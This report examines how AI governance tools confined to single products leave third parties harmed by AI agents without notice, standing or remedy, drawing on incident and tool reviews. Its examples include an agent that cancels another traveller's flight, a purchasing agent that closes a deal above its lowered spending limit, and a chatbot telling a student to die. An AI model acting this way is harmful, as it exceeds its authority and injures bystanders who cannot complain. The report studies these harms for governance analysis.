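# How AI governance tools scoped to single products leave affected third parties without a voice

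## Who is affected by an AI system without using it?

AI governance consists of the laws, company practices and technical controls used to keep artificial intelligence systems in check. Most of these concern the organisations that build or deploy AI systems and the people who use them. AI systems also affect people outside both groups, for example by ranking their job applications, putting their faces in a fake video or cancelling their bookings. Here, a *third party* is anyone affected by an AI system who neither runs it nor chose to use it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents and found that harm fell mostly on people who had not knowingly dealt with the system.

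AI agents make the matter more pressing because they can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm only when somebody acts on what it wrote. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions in other systems over many steps without a person approving each one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives examples such as sending emails, processing refunds and screening job applications. To qualify for the survey of 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a product had to choose its own tools, make at least three calls to them unaided, change things on a computer and cope with vague instructions.

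### Five roles in one example

In a hypothetical case, a letting agency buys an AI agent for property management from a software company. The agency has no technical staff, so it hires a contractor, who connects the agent to the agency's mailbox and calendar, sets its permissions and keeps it running. A manager asks the agent to find a tenant for the second-floor flat and get the boiler fixed. The agent reads forty applications and forwards five. It also books three plumbers for the same morning and cancels two of them an hour beforehand.

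The software company is the *developer*, the person or organisation that builds a model or system. The letting agency is the *deployer*, an organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own work or service. The contractor is the *operator*, the person or organisation that sets up and runs this agent. The manager is the *user*, the person or organisation that gives a system its task or acts on its output. The applicants and the plumbers are third parties.

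Real cases rarely fit these roles so neatly. An agency that set up its own agent would be both deployer and operator, and someone who runs an agent on a laptop at home is both operator and user, with no deployer. There may also be two developers, because the company that sells an agent has often built it around another company's model. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Agents can also give tasks to other agents, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts an AI that makes the first request as a user. Here a user is always a person or an organisation, because a complaint has to reach somebody who can answer it.

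A third party is someone affected by an AI system who did not choose to use it, even if they interact with it directly. For example, a job applicant who must interview with a chatbot is a third party because the employer chose to use it.

Official texts use some of these words differently, which can mislead readers. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, the closest term to developer is "provider", and "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. NIST, the American standards agency, uses "third party" in nearly the opposite sense from this report. In *Appendix A* of its guidance on managing AI risk, "third-party entities" are outside suppliers and evaluators, who help make the system. NIST calls the people the system affects "affected individuals/communities", who "do not necessarily interact" with it.

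*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses another near-synonym, "AI subject", for any person, group or organisation that an AI system affects. The term is wider than "third party" because it includes users. The paper gives two incidents from November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The student and the outlets were all AI subjects, but only the outlets were third parties, because the student was a user.

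Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets out whom the law covers, lists "affected persons" in the Union alongside providers and deployers, but the definitions in Article 3 don't include the term. The European Parliament's draft, available from Digital Policy Alert, defined it, but the final Act left the definition out. The Act also excludes purely personal use from the deployer's duties. If someone's home agent double-books three florists for a family wedding, the florists are third parties, but the person who started the agent owes them nothing as a deployer under the Act.

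### Three kinds of third party

A *decision subject* is a third party about whom a system helps to make a decision, such as a job applicant, a benefits claimant or one of the thirty-five people whose applications the letting agent did not forward. Decision subjects usually know which organisation they were dealing with, because they applied to it, but they often can't see that it used software to sort the applications.

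A *depicted person* is someone whom a system's output shows or describes. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who appears in a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic image, recording or video) without knowing that it exists. Another example is a real person whom a chatbot's answer describes falsely. The depicted person may never have dealt with anyone involved, and may learn of the output only when an acquaintance passes it on. The user who made it may be anonymous.

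A *bystander* is someone whose property, work or account an AI system affects while doing something else. The two plumbers are bystanders, and so are the magazine editors in Li and colleagues' data who received so many machine-written submissions that they closed their online portals. Bystanders tend to notice the damage quickly but have trouble finding out what caused it, since a cancelled booking looks the same whether a person or an agent cancelled it.

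One person can fall into more than one of the three kinds. If the letting agent wrote to a former landlord and misdescribed an applicant, that applicant would be both a decision subject and a depicted person. Some harms fit none of the three. Li and colleagues also count communities, such as visual artists, and society as a whole among those harmed by AI, and it is much less clear who could bring a complaint for them.

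### Governance tools and modular scoping

A *governance tool* is any instrument that people use to keep AI in check, from a checklist, audit or log to a legal reporting duty. Four examples show the range:

- A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system and the tests it ran on it. Staufer and colleagues found cards written for the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of their 30 products.
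- An approval prompt halts an agent until the user confirms the next step. Some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments.
- An incident-reporting duty obliges a company to tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems report these to the national authorities that supervise the market and, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, not to the public.
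- A securities filing tells investors what could go wrong at a company. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, AI risks among them. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities.

*Modular scoping* means limiting each governance tool to one area, such as a product, a stage or a kind of harm, and leaving the rest to other tools. The card covers one product, the prompt covers one kind of step, the reporting duty covers one class of system and a short list of grave harms, and the filing covers risks that matter to one company's investors.

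There is a decent case for working this way, because no single organisation sees everything. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that businesses build on a platform from the software company HubSpot. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which a business will use its agent, and the business can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour. A rule that holds each company responsible for the part it controls is easier to write and enforce than one that holds both responsible for everything.

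### A say before release and a complaint after harm

People outside a system can influence it at two points. They can have a *say before release*, when an organisation asks people the system might affect for their views, or at least tries to identify them. Or they can make a *complaint after harm*, when someone who was affected asks for a remedy.

Several governance tools give affected people something like a say. EU law requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which must identify, among other things, the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect. NIST's risk framework places "potentially impacted individuals and communities" in a separate audience that NIST says informs the primary one. In its comment on the framework's second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union objected to giving affected communities a merely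 "consultative" role and wanted them to be key decision-makers.

Even a strong say in a consultation would not help the plumbers, because consultations consider groups and likely effects, while a complaint is about what happened to one person on one occasion. Agents widen this gap because a general-purpose agent chooses whom to deal with as it works. The letting agency could have foreseen that tradespeople would be involved, but not which two would lose a morning's work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the EU assessments may suit agents poorly when the concern is unequal treatment.

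A complaint channel does not make up for the lack of a say either. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the main international standard on what companies owe to the people they harm. Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join grievance mechanisms (channels through which people can raise a concern and have it dealt with). The official commentary says that these mechanisms can complement engagement with affected people but cannot substitute for it. It also says that people should be able to raise a concern when they believe a company *will* harm them, without waiting for the harm to occur.

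### The complaint path

A harmed person needs six things for a complaint to have any effect. Together they make up the *complaint path*, a standard created for this report that has no legal force.

*Notice* means that the person knows an AI system was involved. The plumber sees that a booking was cancelled but not that an agent was involved. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. They used public documents up to the end of 2025, so a few of those agents may disclose this even though their developers haven't documented it.

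*A named responsible party* is a person or organisation who can receive the complaint. Knowing that "an AI" cancelled the job is little help if four businesses and employees were involved. Technical identification solves part of this problem. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 products that signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify that a request came from that product, but not who gave the agent its task.

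*Standing* is the right to have a complaint or claim considered. Courts decide it with a legal test, but in a company it can depend on something as mundane as a support form that requires a customer number, which the plumber, who isn't a customer, doesn't have.

*Evidence* is anything that shows what the system did and how that led to the harm, such as logs, messages and the instructions the agent received. Developers, deployers and operators hold nearly all of it. In recommendations summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the UN's human rights chief warned of excessive trade-secret claims that impede access to justice.

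*A body with power to act* can make someone change something. It may be the company itself, a regulator, an ombudsman (an independent official who settles disputes outside court) or a court. A public database of AI incidents can record the plumber's lost morning but has no power to order compensation.

A *remedy* stops a harm, corrects it, compensates for it or prevents the next one. The rejected applicant probably wants a person to read the form again. The plumber wants the money, and somebody shown in a deepfake wants it taken down.

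A single missing step often ends a complaint, though the steps need not come in this order. A court may order a company to hand over evidence, and a regulator may trace a responsible party whom the complainant could not have found.

The closest established standard is Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles, which lists eight criteria for judging grievance mechanisms outside the courts. The first seven apply to all such mechanisms, whether a state or a company runs them, and the eighth only to those that companies help to run.

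| Criterion in Principle 31 | What it asks of a mechanism | Nearest link in the complaint path |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and it answers for fair conduct | A body with power to act |
| Accessible | Those people know about it and get help with barriers to using it | Standing, and part of notice |
| Predictable | Clear steps, rough timings and known possible outcomes | None |
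| Equitable | Fair access to information, advice and expertise | Evidence |
| Transparent | News of progress for the parties, and public information on performance | None |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes in line with international human rights | Remedy |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons that help to prevent future harm | Remedy, where it prevents the next harm |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Consultation on its design, and agreed solutions | None |

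The UN criteria cover quality more fully. A complaint that passed along all six links but took three years, with no word to the complainant in between, would fail under Principle 31 but not under the complaint path. However, the criteria assume that the complainant knows whom to complain about. The commentary's list of barriers to access includes language, literacy, cost, distance, fear of reprisals and not having heard of the mechanism, but it omits not knowing who or what did the harm. This omission is understandable in a standard for business in general, since villagers whose river a mine has polluted can usually identify the mine. A United Nations (2025) working group has since addressed how to secure access to remedy when businesses and states buy and deploy AI. For a third party to an AI agent, notice and a named responsible party are the links most likely to fail first, so the complaint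 path counts them separately.

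## How does dividing governance by product leave third parties out?

Modular scoping resembles the way programmers build software. Since the 1970s they have divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that each do one job. A programmer who adds card payments to a booking site only needs to know what to send the payment module and what comes back, not how the module works. That exchange happens at the module's interface, which hides the workings behind it. This "information hiding" lets many people work on one system without anyone having to understand all of it.

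In AI, the modules often belong to different companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes chains of organisations that jointly produce what a system does, with data flowing between them. Each organisation keeps control of its own part and offers it to the next as a service. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own.

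Third parties drop out of such a chain in four steps:

1. Each company sees its own part and the interfaces on either side of it.
2. It accepts responsibility for what it can see and control, and its contracts reflect that.
3. Governance tools come to fit the same parts. The people who use each tool work at the company itself or across an interface from it, usually as a customer or supplier.
4. A third party stands at none of these interfaces, so nobody has the job of hearing their complaint.

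Research on engineers and supply chains gives some support to the first two steps. The last two are a claim about governance tools in general, and only a survey of those tools can test it.

### What engineers leave to somebody else

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from four continents about which harms they saw as theirs to address. The participants included employees of companies ranging from small start-ups to large multinationals, university researchers, and contributors to open-source projects. They readily accepted that AI could do harm, but they often regarded the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their ability or responsibility and expected someone else in the supply chain to deal with them.

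Whom engineers held responsible depended on their position in the supply chain. One near the start compared the situation to selling pipe-making equipment to a customer who used it to make gun barrels. Another, who built machine-translation demonstrations out of existing components, declined full responsibility for the underlying framework. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. Closer to the end of the chain, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

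Some ethical problems got attention, mainly those an engineer could treat as a self-contained task. Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. A researcher on military AI worried more about measurable bias in a weapon than about bias in his customers' choice of targets. Teams often left other ethics work undone or gave it to contractors. One contractor wrote a team's first model card (a short document on a model's performance and limits).

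In one case, the people at risk were clearly third parties. A client asked an engineer's company to track garment workers on video and called the project "object tracking". The engineer watched the footage, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the software would record a worker on a break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. The workers were protected only because the engineer had watched the footage and disliked what she saw.

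*AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) attributes the pattern to scattered knowledge. To feel responsible for a harm, an engineer would need to know where the data came from and how customers will use the system, but modularity makes both harder to find out.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals, so the interviews show how engineers explain their choices but can't show how common the attitude is. The interviews also took place before the current wave of AI agents.

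### How far each company can see

An engineer who wanted to look further along the chain would soon reach what Cobbe and colleagues call the *accountability horizon*, the point beyond which an organisation in a supply chain cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those organisations deal with, but it may know nothing of the connections beyond that. In the letting example, the company behind the model knows the software company and might know of the letting agency, but it does not know that the plumbers exist.

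This undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a company built a system and where others use it. Often, as with HubSpot and its customers, nobody knows enough about both. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that risk management, which the EU AI Act relies on, suits these supply chains. The chain can also change from one run to the next, since one service's output may determine which service is used after it. In such cases, it may not be clear which companies were involved until afterwards.

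The difficulty is older than AI services. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, wrote in 1996 about the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her four barriers to accountability and identifies new challenges from machine learning.

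Information also loses accuracy as it passes along the chain, and the errors can harm decision subjects. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) considered an employer's hiring tool that relies on other companies' services to process applications. The tool's developer must explain each rejection but cannot inspect its suppliers' models, so it combines their explanations with its own. Each explanation has some error. For *d* companies in a line, Hopkins and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected error that contains the factor *C*^(*d*−1), where *C* depends on the models and on how noisy each company's explanations are. If *C* is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

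They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing the combined explanations with explanations from somebody with access to the whole system. As the chain grew, the two pointed in increasingly different directions, and an applicant who followed the combined explanation had to change more to reverse the decision. Because the networks were toy examples, the simulations are weak evidence of how large the effect is in real hiring.

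Agents add another difficulty because they deal with organisations outside their own supply chain. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. No authority gives every agent on the open web an identity, so even a complete log may not show whose agent did what.

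Nobody seems to have measured how far the horizon usually extends. The literature review in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls documentation of the relationships between these organisations relatively underdeveloped.

### Why suppliers listen to customers

Customers can't see the whole chain either, but they have two ways to get a supplier's attention. They can end the relationship, for example by cancelling a subscription, or try to repair it by complaining or proposing improvements. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options *exit* and *voice*. A supplier has good reason to listen to a complaint if the customer may otherwise leave.

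Third parties have no such relationship to end. The plumbers can't cancel the letting agency's subscription to its AI agent. They can refuse to work for the agency again, but the agency may never learn why, and the software company almost certainly won't. Their lost morning is an *externality*, a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. The AI agent's price doesn't include that cost, so neither the buyer nor the seller saves money by preventing it.

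Bad publicity can give outsiders a kind of voice. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said his company had cancelled a contract after widespread reports that the customer was using its software unethically. He thought the owners acted because public opinion affected profits. This works for a scandal, but few newspapers would report a small harm, such as a plumber losing two hours' work.

### A cancelled flight

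Suppose Anna Martin uses an AI travel agent from a start-up, which runs it on another company's model. The start-up also buys a product that controls the agent's permissions and logs its actions. Anna asks the agent to cancel her Friday flight and book one for Thursday. The agent finds a conference organiser's message in her inbox that lists every speaker's booking reference. It picks the reference of another speaker, Paul Martin, enters it on the airline's website with the surname Martin, and asks Anna whether to cancel the Friday flight for Martin. She clicks yes. Paul learns at the airport that his booking has been cancelled, and the flight is full.

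The case is invented, but agents with the necessary abilities exist. Reid and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, whose agents could check in to flights and manage personal accounts on the open web.

Paul is a bystander who has never dealt with the start-up, the model company or the company that sold the logging product. He can complain to the airline as its customer, but the airline has a record of a cancellation with the correct reference and surname, so its staff may reasonably conclude that he cancelled the flight himself.

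Five governance tools apply to this agent. The model company publishes *model documentation*. The start-up keeps a *risk register*, an internal list of what could go wrong and who has to deal with it. The *permission and logging product* prompts Anna for approval and records each step. The *platform terms* are the contract under which the start-up uses the model. *Incident law* imposes reporting duties, such as those in the EU.

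The table rates typical versions of these tools by what they do for Paul. "Part" means he gets something useful but incomplete. "Inside" means a company has this link or could act on it, but Paul has no access to it.

| Link | Model documentation | Risk register | Permissions and logs | Platform terms | Incident law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | No | No | No | No |
| Named responsible party | Part | Inside | Inside | Inside | Grave harm only |
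| Standing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evidence | Part | Inside | Inside | No | Grave harm only |
| Body with power to act | No | No | No | Inside | Grave harm only |
| Remedy | No | Inside | Inside | Inside | Grave harm only |

No tool gives Paul notice that an agent cancelled his flight, or standing to have a complaint considered. Most of the other links exist, but he can't use them. The log would show which account's agent cancelled the flight, but Paul doesn't know the log exists, and the vendor's customer is the start-up. The model company could suspend the start-up for breaking its terms, but Paul is not a party to that contract. The "inside" remedies might prevent the next mistake but would not pay for his new ticket. Incident law also offers him little, because a missed flight isn't among the grave harms that companies must report.

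Someone who belongs to the same scheme is better off. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can at least use the dispute process of the marketplace where both companies trade, whereas Paul and the start-up share no marketplace.

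These ratings could change with little effort. A start-up that accepted complaints from people without an account would immediately give them some standing, though Paul would still have to find out which start-up to write to.

All six links must also hold at once. If each holds with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, all six hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each holds with probability 0.7, the figure is about 12%. These numbers are illustrative, and the links probably aren't independent in practice, since a company that answers outsiders' emails is also more likely to share its logs. With every link at 0.9, the true figure could be as low as 40%, if no two links ever failed together, or as high as 90%, if all six always failed together.

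By the same arithmetic, improving one tool helps Paul little. If the links are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, a perfect log from the logging vendor would raise evidence to 1 but increase the chance of a complete path only from 12% to 17%.

### Is modularity really the cause?

Another possible explanation is that third parties are left out because they don't pay for the tools, and that the number of products matters little. If one company sold deployers a single product covering documentation, risks, permissions, logs, terms and incident reports, there would be no gaps between tools. But deployers would be the ones paying, and they would mostly ask for features that helped deployers, so third parties like Paul would still have no way to complain.

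Cobbe and colleagues give this explanation some support, arguing that AI providers arrange supply chains to keep control while minimising their legal responsibility. Standard contracts let a provider change or withdraw a service at will, yet disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. Nissenbaum observed that software vendors in the 1990s similarly wanted strong ownership rights over their products but as little liability as possible. On this account, incentives help produce the modularity, so the two are hard to treat as separate causes.

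Widder and Nafus also accept that profit plays a part, but they consider modularity central to how engineers understand their responsibilities. They did not compare modular companies with a matched group that builds everything in-house, and Cobbe and colleagues' argument is conceptual, so neither work can show which cause matters more.

Data protection law is a useful test because it covers only personal data but gives rights to anyone the data concern, including people who aren't customers. A narrow tool can therefore help outsiders if legislators design it for them, which suggests that modularity isn't the whole explanation. Cobbe and colleagues point to a ruling by the EU's top court that people have a right to know who has received their data. However, the accountability horizon weakens this right, because a company that doesn't know the recipients may name only categories of recipient,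 which is far less useful to somebody trying to trace a mistake.

Both causes probably matter, but for different links. Who pays better explains the lack of notice and standing, since no company in the flight example would earn anything by providing them. Modularity better explains why evidence and the names of those responsible are spread across several companies. An all-in-one product would put the log, the account details and the risk register in one place, which would help a regulator or court but still give Paul no way to start a complaint. Legislators and courts can create standing where a market doesn't, as in product-liability law, which can impose duties towards people who never bought the product.

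Another objection is that narrow tools do their own jobs better. A company that logs AI activity might do both jobs badly if it also had to judge compensation claims. Hopkins and colleagues see the division of AI work as a normal sign of a maturing industry, because it cuts costs and lets companies specialise. They add that real modularity, in which components keep their properties when joined, would make it easier to trace failures and assign liability. But AI components tend to blend. Once a company has further trained another company's model on its own data, it is hard to tell which behaviour came from which source. The supply chain thus divides responsibility among parts whose effects are hard to separate.

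It would be possible to keep the narrow tools and make somebody responsible for connecting them. Widder and Nafus set out three options:

- **Work within the modules.** A model card could travel with the model, and each company could add what it knows. Managers would state more clearly who does which ethics task. Widder and Nafus expect this to continue the exclusion of affected groups unless somebody finds a way to build their participation in.
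- **Strengthen the interfaces.** Customers could routinely ask suppliers harder questions, for example about consent for training data, and contracts could oblige suppliers to answer. The drawbacks that Widder and Nafus list include the lack of any built-in process for hearing people who suffer harm.
- **Reject modularity.** Developers could build software together with the people it will affect. One team met community health workers in North Carolina weekly for 19 months, and every other week for six more, to create a patient intake form.

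Only the third option gives affected people a reliable place in the process. It works much better for a form that serves a known community than for an agent that may deal with anybody.

### Who counts as affected?

The argument that Paul deserves a hearing draws on the *all-affected principle* in democratic theory, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects its appeal to the intuition that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control.

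Many theories of democracy start instead with a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Fung and Gray describe people outside such a territory who have no democratic means of influencing a decision that profoundly affects their interests. A company that hears complaints only from its customers leaves outsiders in a similar position. The comparison is loose, since a start-up isn't a government and Anna's instruction wasn't a collective decision. But the start-up did decide how its agent would treat people like Paul.

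The main objection is that "all affected" has no clear limit. Anna's change of plan also affects whoever would have bought the last seat on Thursday, the driver waiting for Paul and the audience at his talk. The political philosopher Robert Goodin would include everybody whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the idea, defends his reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't settle who belongs in a decision-making group, which was its original purpose. It also questions whether everybody should have an equal right to take part if that right depends on their interests, which may differ.

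*Equity, Social Justice and the All-Affected Principle* answers that the principle concerns who deserves inclusion, not how to organise institutions. The chapter limits the principle to people's essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives, though somebody would still have to decide which interests are essential.

It is easier to limit who can complain after harm than who gets a say before release. Before releasing the agent, the start-up would have to consider almost every air passenger. After the cancellation, one identifiable person, Paul, has lost a seat, and a rule could allow complaints from anyone with that kind of direct loss. The rule would exclude the traveller who narrowly missed the last Thursday seat, which seems acceptable. It would also exclude travellers who each pay slightly more because agents buy up the cheapest fares. Their combined loss could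 be far larger than Paul's, and a public authority acting for all of them would probably serve them better than thousands of separate complaints.

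## How strong is the evidence that third parties are left out?

Three studies give good evidence that AI governance neglects third parties, but much weaker evidence that modular scoping is the reason. They draw on a collection of real tools, a set of reported incidents and a sample of documents about AI agents. This brings them closer to showing how governance tools in general treat third parties, which Paul's cancelled flight and five typical tools can't do.

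### Whom the tools are for

For *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues searched two academic databases for work on responsible AI. They found 1,313 papers, including five earlier reviews whose tools they added to the list. They then narrowed the list to 226 practical tools, such as checklists, software packages and documentation templates.

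They then labelled each tool with the roles it addressed and the stages of an AI system's life it covered. The nine stages run from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring a system in operation. The six roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and "impacted communities" (anyone a system affects directly or indirectly, and their advocates). Impacted communities are the nearest match to third parties. A rejected job applicant would belong to this group and not to the end-users, who in this study are people who use a model's output for an organisation's purposes.

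Kuehnert and colleagues called a tool validated if its own documentation described some test of whether it was usable or effective. Of the 82 validated tools, 64 (78.0%) addressed developers, nine (11.0%) addressed end-users and eight (9.8%) addressed impacted communities, though one tool can count towards several roles. The tools therefore leave out the staff who work with AI almost as often as the people it affects, and the widest gap is between those who build AI and everyone else.

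The labels look fairly reliable. Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset, and their agreement on roles was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the paper reports 151 unvalidated tools and 82 validated ones, which add up to 233 instead of 226. The reported percentages, 63.7% and 36.3%, fit 144 and 82, so 151 is probably the error. If so, it doesn't affect the figures for validated tools.

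An appendix lists the validated tools for each role, but only seven of the eight for impacted communities. The eighth is probably a browser extension, described in the main text, that shows people who might be targeting them with political advertisements. The others include model cards, a method for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and Microsoft's "community jury", which brings community members into decisions about a system. Another tool can detect whether a developer trained a model on a particular person's writing. It could give that person notice and some evidence, and the jury gives community members a say before release. But as Kuehnert and colleagues describe them, none of the eight gives a harmed person a remedy or access to a body with the power to act.

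Kuehnert and colleagues also conclude that many of these tools concentrate on monitoring, so affected people get a voice only once harm may have begun. Their appendix doesn't support this well. It lists two tools for impacted communities at the monitoring stage (three with the browser extension), but five at problem formulation, when designers turn a business need into a technical plan. The timing problem is clearer at the first stage, when an organisation could still decide not to use AI, because the community jury is the only validated tool that gives impacted communities a role there.

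The 9.8% figure could understate or overstate what third parties have. The search terms listed in the paper include "auditing", "transparency" and "risk management" but not "complaint", "appeal" or "redress", so the search may have missed tools built for people with a grievance. The review also excluded tools meant for governments. But it accepted made-up case studies as validation, which could make the figure too high. Model cards, which are supposed to serve impacted communities, qualified with two such case studies. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research in which the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms.

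Kuehnert and colleagues report that an earlier review of audit tools, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), found the same emphasis on technical work. It also found that many of the tools involved no obvious consultation with practitioners or affected people. The two reviews aren't independent, though, because Ojewale and colleagues' collection of tools was one of the five that Kuehnert and colleagues drew on.

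### Whom AI has harmed

Reported incidents suggest that generative AI does not mostly harm its users, which makes the shortage of tools for third parties more important. Li and colleagues took their 499 incidents from two public databases whose staff review each entry by hand. Two researchers coded the incidents separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. They recorded up to two harmed groups per incident and separated people who had directly and intentionally interacted with the system from everyone else.

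Individuals other than the user were harmed most often, followed by society as a whole and then individual users. The published chart shows these totals as bars without exact numbers, but Li and colleagues give counts by type of harm. They recorded 178 harms to autonomy, mainly impersonation and the loss of people's rights in their work or likeness. All but one of these fell on individuals or organisations other than the user. Of the 106 political and economic harms they recorded, all but one fell on society.

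An earlier study reached nearly the opposite result. *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of AI. They linked 198 of their 499 incidents, about 40%, to malicious use, mostly involving deepfakes. People who make deepfakes to defraud or humiliate are using the system as intended, and the victim is nearly always someone else. Velázquez and colleagues found that most harms in their broader set were not malicious. Like Li and colleagues, a smaller study of speech generators, which can also imitate real people, found that most of the harm falls on people other than the user.

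This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. One team coded by hand and the other used language models, so the difference in method could explain some of the gap. Some of the people in Velázquez and colleagues' majority may also be third parties, such as a job applicant who has to interview with an employer's chatbot. Their result rules out citing Li and colleagues' finding as a fact about AI in general, but it does not show that AI mostly harms people who chose to use it.

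Even for generative AI, the incident data probably exaggerates the share of third parties. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a talk on the same incidents, Li and Bickersteth (2025) warn that the databases may overrepresent sensational cases and those affecting well-resourced people such as celebrities. A deepfake of a film star, for example, fits both descriptions and harms a third party. The databases also record single events, so they miss harms that build up slowly. Some of those, such as addiction or the loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users.

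The coding rules add some uncertainty. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers assumed the worst. A single incident can also count as harm to both a user and someone else. In one of the talk's examples, a Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researchers coded the lawyer as a harmed user and the client as a harmed individual other than the user.

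But incident databases undercount small losses like the plumbers', which rarely reach the news. The incidents are therefore good evidence that generative AI harms many depicted people, and much weaker evidence about bystanders. They are also weak evidence of how many victims could use a complaint path, since a victim such as society as a whole can't file a complaint.

### What documents about AI agents leave out

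Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, studied agents directly. They read 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Their concern was that people use agents precisely to avoid watching every step, so the software and procedures around the agent have to do the checking instead. To test whether they do, Shi and DiFranzo follow one action through seven stages. In the flight example, the stages would look like this:

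1. **Permission** settles who authorised the agent to do what. Anna authorised it to change her own booking.
2. **Action** is the step that changes something in the world, here the cancellation of Paul's booking.
3. **Trace** is the evidence that connects the request to the result. The start-up's logging product holds it.
4. **Checkpoint** is a pause while somebody can still stop the action. Anna got one, but the prompt showed only the surname that she and Paul share.
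5. **Validation** is a check by something sufficiently independent of the agent. A separate program could have compared the booking reference with Anna's ticket.
6. **Recovery** reverses the damage or compensates for it. The flight is full, so Paul would need another ticket or his money back.
7. **Contestation** lets a user or affected person challenge the action and obtain a review. Paul has no way to start one.

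The stages have to connect to one another for the same action. A checkpoint before the agent deletes a file doesn't help when the agent sends a damaging email, and a log doesn't help someone who can't identify the action it records.

Shi and DiFranzo coded how clearly each document described these and related functions. They coded a function as "partial" if the document mentioned a mechanism without enough detail to show how it worked, and as "absent" if the document made clear that the function was missing.

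| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independence of validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

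Three rows add up to 62 because Shi and DiFranzo judged that checkpoints, validation and recovery each didn't apply to one document.

Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. That document was a general work on designing AI that people can challenge, not a description of a particular agent.

A single researcher did the coding and the study reports no check by a second, so the numbers depend on one person's judgement, especially about which cases were "clear" and which were "partial". If a more generous coder had counted a quarter of the partial cases for contestation as clear, the number of clear cases would have risen from one to eight. That is still far below 30, so a second coder would probably also have found a gap, though its size might have been different.

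The choice of documents is a bigger problem. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately selected documents that described how an agent acts, which helps explain why so many scored well on tools and traces. Most were also research papers, whose writers want to demonstrate a new technique and have little reason to discuss complaints. The 17 documents that weren't research papers showed a similar gap, with 11 clear on tools and one on contestation, but that is a small sample. A keyword search of the texts found the same pattern, but it could only detect words about checks and complaints, not whether any procedure worked.

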